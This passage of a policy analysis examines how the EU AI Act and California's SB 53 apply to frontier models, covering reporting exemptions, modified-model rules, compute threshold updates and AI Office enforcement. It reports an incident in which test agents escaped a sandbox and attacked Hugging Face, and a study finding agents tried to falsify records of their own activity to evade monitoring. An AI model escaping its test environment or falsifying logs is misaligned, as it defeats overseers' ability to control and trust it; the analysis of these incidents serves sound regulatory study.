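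Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day, a week after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. If developers had been required to report such near misses within five days, a regulator would have heard about this one by 2 July, six days before the escape that led to the attack. The regulator might not have acted, but it would have had a reason to ask questions.

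### Whether the AI Act covered the models

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the AI Office. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market. But HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) argues that the reporting duty could apply if the consequences amount to a "serious incident" under the Act.

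The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" in such a case. His reading fits the exemption's likely purpose of protecting experiments that stay in the laboratory. But OpenAI never chose to test its models on Hugging Face, and a court might hesitate to call an accident a real-world test.

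The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Pistillo sets out two arguments that could lead to this result:

1. The Act's definition of placing on the market covers supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity. A company's own business is a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines include a model used for internal processes among their examples.
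2. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A coding agent that a laboratory's staff use every day might qualify.

Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive, but parts of the Act's text count against it. Recital 97 also excludes a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

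Both arguments are stronger for an assistant that writes a laboratory's code than for a prototype in a closed test. A later release would not bring the prototype under the Act either, since OpenAI did not plan one. HSF Kramer notes that in July OpenAI had called it a "pre-release model", while the August report says it was not intended for release. On a strict reading, a developer's duties could depend on which description is right, and the developer supplies the description.

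The Code of Practice doesn't clearly settle when duties begin. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* interprets the Code's incident duties as applying throughout a model's life, not only at deployment. This interpretation supports applying them to a model that a company is testing before sale, but less clearly to one it never means to sell.

GPT-5.6 Sol may be a simpler case, because the exemption covers only testing done before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU when the tests took place, the exemption would not cover that model's part in the attack.

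Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be very broad.

One reason to keep some exemption is that testers have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and companies might run fewer tests if each one brought the full set of upper-tier duties. This is a good argument against requiring a complete risk report before every experiment, but not against requiring a secure test environment, at least for models above the compute threshold.

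EU data protection law offers a simpler approach to reporting. HSF Kramer explains that an organisation responsible for personal data must notify the regulator of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, whether a human or an AI agent caused it. The AI Act could similarly require a developer to report serious harm that its model causes outside the company, whether or not the model is on the market. Küsters makes a comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. A duty like this would place almost no burden on a university with a weak model, because the university would have nothing to report.

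### What California's law covers

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using its own models and send summaries to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

It is less clear that the developer would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Under the definitions Mayer Brown (2025) lists, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits "catastrophic risk" to risks of mass casualties or very large property damage.

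The closest fit is probably a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify records of their own activity, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. SB 53 might therefore not have required a report, even though it expressly covers internal use.

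### How a model changes after release

A model can also become more dangerous after release without anyone training a new base model. Cheap further training can make it more capable, and so can letting it reason for longer, which took Claude Opus 4.6 several steps further in the simulated network attack. Tools let a model do more without changing its parameters. With access to a computer, for example, a model that could otherwise only describe a cyberattack can attempt it, read the error message and try again.

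A compute threshold is a poor way to detect any of these changes, because they add little or nothing to a model's training compute.

Mayer Brown notes that SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The requirement covers changes by the original developer. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model would normally not be a frontier developer.

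### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model still counts as the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the large pre-training run, so the provider's existing duties continue with each new version. This is reasonable because the company remains responsible for the risks whatever it calls the version.

Under the guidelines, anyone else who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper tier, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

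One third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the upper-tier threshold. AllenAI's preference training for Tülu 405B used a tiny fraction of that. The rule therefore exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, including the many firms that do so for narrow tasks such as writing insurance letters. If a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification. The modifier might, for example, add details of its new training data to the existing documentation.

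The one-third test works less well when a small change is dangerous. Suppose a chemical company downloads an open model with 200 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of its own laboratory notes and publishes the result for other chemists. By the usual rule of thumb, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 200 billion × 50 million, or 6 × 10^19, FLOP. The test requires about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much.

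If the new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company still isn't a provider under that test, so it has no duty under Article 55 to look for the danger. The Commission could argue that the compute figure is only indicative and that the systemic risk has changed significantly, but the company would have had little reason to expect that argument when it published the model. The original developer still has upper-tier duties and should have considered fine-tuning, but it could hardly have tested its model with notes it had never seen.

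### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another Joint Research Centre study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), proposes judging whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. A regulator could measure this directly by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. It could also use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute and data used for the modification, once experiments had shown how well these predict changes in behaviour.

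The study sets no threshold for when a model becomes new and does not address when a modification creates systemic risk. Those choices would determine what happened to the chemical company. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them on chemistry, and the fine-tune corrects 30 wrong chemistry answers without changing any others. Only 3% of all answers have changed, so a 10% threshold would miss the new model. But 60% of the chemistry answers have changed, so the test would catch the model if it measured each dangerous field separately.

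A large change in behaviour can also be harmless. If an insurer trains a model to decline every question that isn't about insurance, most of its answers will change, but it will be less useful to someone planning a poisoning. The table compares the one-third rule with two ways of measuring behaviour.

| Modification | More than one third of the original compute | Large change across all answers | Large gain in a dangerous field |
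|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fine-tune on chemistry notes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune that restricts the model to insurance | No | Yes | No |
| Same model on faster chips | No | No | No |
| General training with half the original compute | Yes | Probably | Depends on the results |

Only a test for gains in dangerous fields singles out the chemistry model, but direct tests are also the most expensive. Thousands of people fine-tune models, and most could not afford extensive testing. Proxies would cost less, but Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Their doubt also counts against the one-third rule, which uses compute to estimate how much a model has changed.

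A narrower duty would cost much less. The one-third rule could still apply to general duties, while anyone who publishes or sells a model after training it on specialised chemistry, biology or hacking material would have to run a short test in that field. If the modified model did materially better than the original, the modifier would have to tell the AI Office and delay release until someone had examined the model more closely. The insurer would not have to run any tests, and the chemical company would run only one, whose result it would probably want to know anyway.

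This duty would not stop a terrorist who fine-tunes a downloaded model in secret, because he won't report his results. The main chance to prevent that is when the original developer decides whether to publish the weights. The duty would also miss a company that connects an unmodified model to hacking software. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how much of the system around a model a regulator should consider. If the regulator ignores that system, the model will count as unchanged even if it can now break into networks, when previously it could only describe how to do so.

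## How the rules can be updated after adoption

The one-third rule for modified models appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission could replace it with a stricter rule without anyone else's consent. But it could not use the guidelines to make the chemical company run a safety test that the AI Act doesn't require. Such a new duty needs an amendment to the Act, which Parliament and the Council must both accept.

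The rules can change in six main ways, which the table lists roughly from slowest to fastest.

| Means of change | Who decides | Who can stop it | Time | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Either institution | 8 months for the Omnibus, 3 years for the Act itself | Override the EU treaties |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission, by not publishing its reference | Often several years | Add a duty or change who has one |
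| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months | Change essential elements of the Act |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office and the member states' AI Board, which assess the drafters' text | Either of them, and any company can refuse to sign | About 9 months for the first Code | Change the Act's duties |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Nobody beforehand, but the Court of Justice can disagree later | About 3 months from public consultation in 2025 | Bind developers or courts |
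| Designating one model | The Commission | Nobody beforehand, but the EU courts can annul it | No fixed period | Change the rules for other models |

### Amendments and standards

Only an amendment can change any part of the Act, including its definitions and fines. The final votes can be quick. According to a Council of the EU note on the 2026 Omnibus, Parliament adopted a single compromise amendment on 16 June, which matched what the institutions had already agreed. The changes took effect 41 days later, so the institutions spent most of the eight-month process reaching that agreement.

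The Act's 2024 text also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act does not require an annual review of the compute threshold, although the threshold goes out of date much faster than a list of uses such as recruitment.

Harmonised standards can change the details of the rules without a change to the Act. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it is good enough. A developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. The Code of Practice does not provide this presumption.

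The drawback of standards is that they can be slow to arrive. Legal 500 notes that the late arrival of standards for high-risk systems was one reason for the Omnibus's postponement. If standards for foundation models are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Standards and specifications only describe how to meet duties a developer already has, so neither can bring the newcomer's efficient model into the upper tier.

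### Why delegated acts stop at non-essential elements

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can use a delegated act to change only "non-essential" elements of a law, and that law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. Voters elect Parliament, and national governments send ministers to the Council, but nobody elects the Commission's officials. The limits in Article 290 stop those officials from rewriting the core of a law and undoing a bargain that elected politicians had made.

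The Court of Justice set this limit in 2012, in a case about EU sea borders. The Council had the power to supplement non-essential parts of an earlier law, and used it to adopt rules that let border guards stop and search ships. Parliament challenged the rules, and the Court annulled them because giving guards such powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which was a political choice for the legislature.

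Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks. It can also update the criteria for designating a model and the lists of what developers must document. It cannot add a fifth duty to Article 55 or change the size of the fines.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would probably be lawful, since Parliament and the Council expressly gave the Commission the power to change that number. Raising it to 10^30 would be harder to defend because no known model comes near that figure. The presumption would then cover no one, and the Commission would in practice have abolished most of the upper tier.

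A change to the threshold goes through these steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can add three more months, as *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* explains.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

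Parliament can object to a delegated act by a majority of all its members, and the Council can object by a qualified majority. They can reject an act but cannot amend it. If the Commission adopted an act raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, a Parliament that wanted 3 × 10^25 would have to choose between those two figures. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

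Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end of that first term. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before the term ends, by about November 2028.

These vetoes don't help if the Commission does nothing, because Parliament can block a new threshold but has no vote on a decision to keep the old one. Parliament could ask the EU courts to rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, a case that is easier to make when the law sets a deadline. An earlier law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled in 2015 that the delay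 was unlawful.

A new paragraph in the Omnibus, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 for products whose own safety rules already give equivalent protection. By contrast, Article 51(3) requires a new compute threshold only "when necessary". A government that sued to force a change would first have to prove that it had become necessary, and the Commission would have plenty of room to disagree.

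### Revising the Code and the guidelines

The AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code whenever technology or standards change. Writing the first version took from September 2024 to July 2025, more than two months past the legal deadline. Revising one commitment should be quicker, but signatories would still have to accept the new text. A company that refuses keeps its duties under the Act and has to show another way of meeting them. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, a measure that applies a law uniformly without changing it.

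Interpreting the existing rules is faster still. The European Commission's October 2026 study on the Code's four risk roles uses the ordinary legal methods of looking at a text's wording, context and purpose. Companies can use the study as advice on how to divide up the four roles, but it can't add a fifth role.

Guidelines are not binding, but they affect which models exceed the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data for it. The Commission's guidelines count both, including the compute used to generate answers the developer discards, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the Commission stopped counting compute for private synthetic data, the model would fall below the unchanged threshold of 10^25 and escape the presumption, and neither Parliament nor the Council would have had a chance to object.

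Guidelines are a good place for technical details that need frequent correction. The Commission has reason to consult widely before changing them, because a developer who thinks it counts compute wrongly can challenge it in court, but that could take years.

### Designating a single model

Lowering the threshold to cover the newcomer's model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would also cover many harmless ones. The Commission can avoid this by designating a single model for the upper tier. Under Article 51(1)(b), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, it can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office.

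The panel can send the Commission an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. It must include the facts and its reasons. Only the Commission can designate a model, and it does so after comparing the model with the criteria in Annex XIII, which include size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The developer has the right to comment before the Commission decides against it.

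The upper-tier duties apply as soon as the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can challenge the decision in court. After six months, it can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it gives new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The immediate start is harsh on a small company. By contrast, the Digital Services Act gives a newly designated service four months to meet its extra duties. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026. The designation covered ChatGPT as a very large search service and didn't place any of OpenAI's models in the AI Act's upper tier.

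If a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, four months would be far too long to leave it on sale. But a developer new to the rules can't hire a security team in a day. The Commission could reasonably require the developer to restrict access immediately and allow more time for the paperwork.

Designation has been possible since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could compel developers to answer its questions. During that year, the Commission had to rely on public evidence and whatever developers volunteered. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act, nor does the established press appear to have reported one.

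That doesn't prove that the power is useless, since the Commission needs it only for models below 10^25 FLOP.

### The unresolved update of 10^25

Under Recital 111, the Act's threshold is "initial" and should be adjusted over time as algorithms and hardware improve. By early 2026, the Commission had the power to adjust it, a study for the Commission's science service had recommended 10^26, and the number of covered models was forecast to keep growing.

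In February 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex. Its top priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on foundation models. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting anything that year. Where a law sets no date, the Commission can choose the order of such work.

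Reviewing the threshold is a priority, but the review may not lead to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act that day, the new threshold could have taken effect by about 9 July, before the power to fine developers began. With the longest objection period, it could have taken effect by about 9 October.

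Bertuzzi's article is still the latest firm account of the Commission's position. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the established press appears to have announced a new figure since then, so the 10^25 threshold still seems to be in force. Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission is preparing a change or has privately decided to wait, partly because the Act doesn't require it to publish a decision to keep the threshold.

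The Commission has reasonable grounds to wait. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt some capable, efficient models, and the benchmarks that might identify them aren't ready. The Commission might also want to see what developers report during the first months of enforcement before deciding whom to exempt. But it could explain this publicly, so that a developer planning a training run for 2027 would know what to expect.

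### Review dates and sunset clauses

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then recommends to the legislature whether to change them. The training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test stay in force until the legislature passes a bill to change them.

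The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could check the answer. It must also take advice from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and look at thresholds in federal law and international standards.

This keeps the political choice with elected legislators, but it is slow. A bill that followed the first recommendations and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation, with approval from an expert board. That is closer to the EU's arrangement, except that SB 1047 would have required an annual update.

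The EU and California could each borrow from the other's approach. California requires a yearly review of its threshold by a reviewer who can't change it, while the European Commission can change the EU's threshold but has no fixed date for reviewing it.

A sunset clause puts pressure on legislators to revisit a law, because all or part of it expires on a set date unless they renew it. This is useful for a rule based on a guess, since removing it doesn't require a majority. But a deadlock can also end a protection that most people still want. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

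For severe risks, it is safer to keep the 10^25 presumption in force until the Commission replaces it than to have it expire every two years. An expiry date would give developers covered by the presumption a strong reason to delay its renewal. If replacement of the old threshold were delayed, too many developers would be covered, but the most dangerous models would stay in the tier. An expiry date would suit a paperwork duty better, since a lapse of a few months would do little harm.

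### Indexing the threshold to the largest run

With automatic indexing, no one has to decide whether to update a threshold. The Digital Services Act uses a simple version tied to the EU's population, which companies cannot manipulate. Its threshold of 45 million users represents about 10% of that population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5%.

Legislators could set the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, or have it grow at a fixed rate written into the law. The table applies both options to real figures. In the last column, the threshold starts at the Act's 10^25 in December 2023 and rises fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the compute used for frontier language models has grown.

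| Date | Largest known run | A tenth of that run | Fivefold growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| December 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | Still Grok 4 as of September | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

Under the fixed schedule, the threshold would now be two and a half times the largest known run, so no publicly known model would exceed it. The schedule is easy to plan around, but it would have left the upper tier empty within three years.

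The tenth-of-the-largest rule keeps up with events better, but it can drop a model that has become no safer. It would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, when Meta released it in 2024, then dropped it a year later when Grok 4 became known, only because another company had bought more chips.

Several parties could also move the index:

- A leading company could exaggerate its largest run to raise the threshold and release its own older models.
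- A leading company could keep quiet. If it secretly used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would stay at 5 × 10^25 when it should be 2.5 × 10^26, and smaller rivals between those figures would keep their duties.
- Whoever estimates unpublished runs would have influence without meaning to. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by a factor of 2.2, Epoch AI's average error when it infers compute from test scores, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B is above the lower figure and below the higher one.

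Basing the threshold on the median company instead of the largest would limit how much one company could raise it by overstating its compute. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the median, and the largest training runs at five companies are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 3 × 10^25. If the company with the smallest run claims 10^28, the median rises only to 4 × 10^26 and the threshold to 4 × 10^25. The AI Office could also use confidential figures that it has checked, and limit how far the threshold moves in one year.

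Regulators could reasonably use an index like this to decide which developers are at the frontier, but they shouldn't use it to decide when to stop regulating a dangerous model, because it contains no information about danger.

### Flexibility against certainty

Economists at Bruegel have given reasons both for and against changing the rules. In an interview reported in Chinese by 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens argued that the 10^25 threshold must be re-examined because hundreds of models will pass it in the next few years, and he didn't know how the AI Office would supervise them all. His colleague Mario Mariniello thought that uncertainty, including about how to comply, was much worse for companies than regulation itself. He also warned that loosening the Act could weaken it without helping Europe catch up with the United States.

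These views are compatible. A company can cope with a changing threshold if it knows when and why the threshold will change. Planning is difficult now because a change could come at any time or never.

A year's notice of a change to the threshold would protect nearly every infrastructure plan, since companies make these plans 3 to 12 months before training. But if training efficiency triples each year, a threshold chosen to catch a particular capability would be three times too high by the time it took effect. It makes sense to give notice before lowering the threshold, which adds duties, and to use designation for a model too dangerous to leave until the notice period ends. Raising the threshold needs less notice because it mostly removes duties, although the Commission should still say what happens to models already in the tier.

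A more basic objection is that setting the threshold is more a political choice than a technical one. Choosing 10^26 over 10^25 determines whether a company of 40 people has the same duties as OpenAI, and whether the upper tier is meant to cover the most advanced models or those with dangerous abilities. The Act's wording, "to reflect the state of the art", supports either aim. Legislators left officials to choose between them, and a veto over the final number is a weak check on that choice.

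Published criteria would help here if the legislators wrote them. For instance, legislators could require the threshold to cover roughly the 15 most advanced models and require a separate capability test for weapons. Officials would still have to estimate and measure, but outsiders could see whether the result met the criteria. California's list of considerations partly provides such criteria, though it deals more with what makes a threshold usable than with how many models it should cover.

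Frequent updates also create more occasions for lobbying. Every developer training models with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would save money if the threshold rose, while the benefit of keeping it would be spread thinly across the public. Refusing to update the rules doesn't prevent lobbying, since the same companies can push for an amendment or softer guidelines. With a fixed review date, everyone at least knows when to prepare, including universities and small charities that can't keep staff in Brussels all year.

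The EU could get much of the benefit by adding one sentence to Article 51(3) that requires the Commission to decide each year whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and to publish its reasons. Keeping it at 10^25 might be right, but the Commission would have to explain why.

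## Whether the obligations are enforced and change conduct

An annual decision on the 10^25 threshold would tell developers whether they have the upper-tier duties. It wouldn't show whether they carry them out, or whether the public is safer if they do. For the duties to be effective, three things have to happen:

1. Developers comply.
2. Complying leads them to do something they would not have done anyway.
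3. What they do differently lowers the risk.

A developer can comply with an obligation without changing its conduct, or change its conduct without making its models safer. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models can break into a hospital's network. One developer has run such tests for years, so it submits its results and carries on as before. Another tests its models for the first time but uses an outdated test that every new model passes, so the result doesn't help it decide which safeguards to add.

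Compliance, changed conduct and lower risk each need their own evidence. To show that a developer complies, someone outside the company has to compare its conduct with what the duty requires. To show that the law changed that conduct, researchers need to estimate what the developer would have done without it. They could compare its conduct before and after the duty began, or inside and outside the EU. Lower risk is the hardest to show because the worst harms are rare, so ten years without a nerve-agent attack wouldn't prove that the duties had prevented one. Researchers can instead measure related things, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards, or how quickly a company notices that its AI agents have escaped.

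### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate model providers and penalise them, acting through the AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and Mondaq describe its main powers:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information that show whether it complies.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.
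- It can order the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
- It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

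The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a model provider in at least the past 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool of experts, since many of the best testers work for developers.

A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In an urgent case, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

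Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets insiders report breaches anonymously. Firms that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for severe risks. For example, an OpenAI engineer, unlike a customer, could have known about the alert in June that on-call staff decided was no reason to stop a test.

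### Staff and access to models

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI safety team had 38 people, and its regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

The safety team's 38 people could evaluate roughly 26 models a year if they did nothing else. This assumes that a group of four spends the Code's 20 business days on each of the four main dangers, or 80 working days per model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above the threshold by the end of 2026.

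Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right, although the office would then probably not test an efficient newcomer unless someone alerted it.

The office also has outside help from the scientific panel's 60 independent experts and a newly appointed lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

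Before August, the EU depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May the EU had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. The EU's cybersecurity agency could test a Mythos model only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP report.

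The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by April, although Britain has no law on frontier models. Developers apparently gave the institute access because its staff could tell them something useful. The EU can now demand access, which matters most when a developer has something to hide, but it still needs people who know what to look for. Demanding access could also lead to a dispute with Washington. AFP reports that the US government had heavily restricted the distribution of Mythos abroad, and an EU official expected similar delays in the future.

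### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies already had the requests. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen published that weekend.

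The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound more optional than they are. In some areas of EU law, a company can be fined for misleading the Commission in reply to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. According to Mondaq, the same is true of some requests about AI systems under the Act. But requests to model providers come under Article 91, and the Commission can fine a company for not answering them.

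There were two sets of questions:

- The first concerned security, testing by independent outsiders, and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market.
- The second concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients in the second group alone, while other reports give that figure for all requests combined. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies. Virkkunen said that some providers received no security request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*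 (2026).

A request for information is a step before a possible formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains, and it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which was only loosely true.

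By November, every company had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. The last question is the most useful for judging the law because it is directly about conduct.

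Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have opened one against a model provider under the Act, ordered a model off the market or fined anyone. Four months is too short to conclude much from that. Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, told Sifted in the summer that he expected enforcement to build gradually.

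### Reports that depend on what a developer notices

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained in July that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". The complaint was fair about the Commission's public response, but officials were also working on the matter privately. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both companies. Both had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. For OpenAI, this presumably means before its role became public, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

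These reports are some evidence that the companies complied with the law, and perhaps that it changed their conduct. A company has little other reason to tell regulators in Brussels about an embarrassing failure before the press learns of it. But both companies were about to publish their own accounts, so the law may only have led them to disclose the failures a few days earlier.

Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had nevertheless learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days start only when a developer learns or suspects that its model was involved. For OpenAI, that was a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore meet the deadline and still report an attack only after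 it has ended. This makes the monitoring duty more important than the deadline, but it is also much harder to check.

### What a fine would cost

The two limits on a fine, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion, like the large laboratory in the earlier comparison of four developers, could face a fine of up to $600 million.

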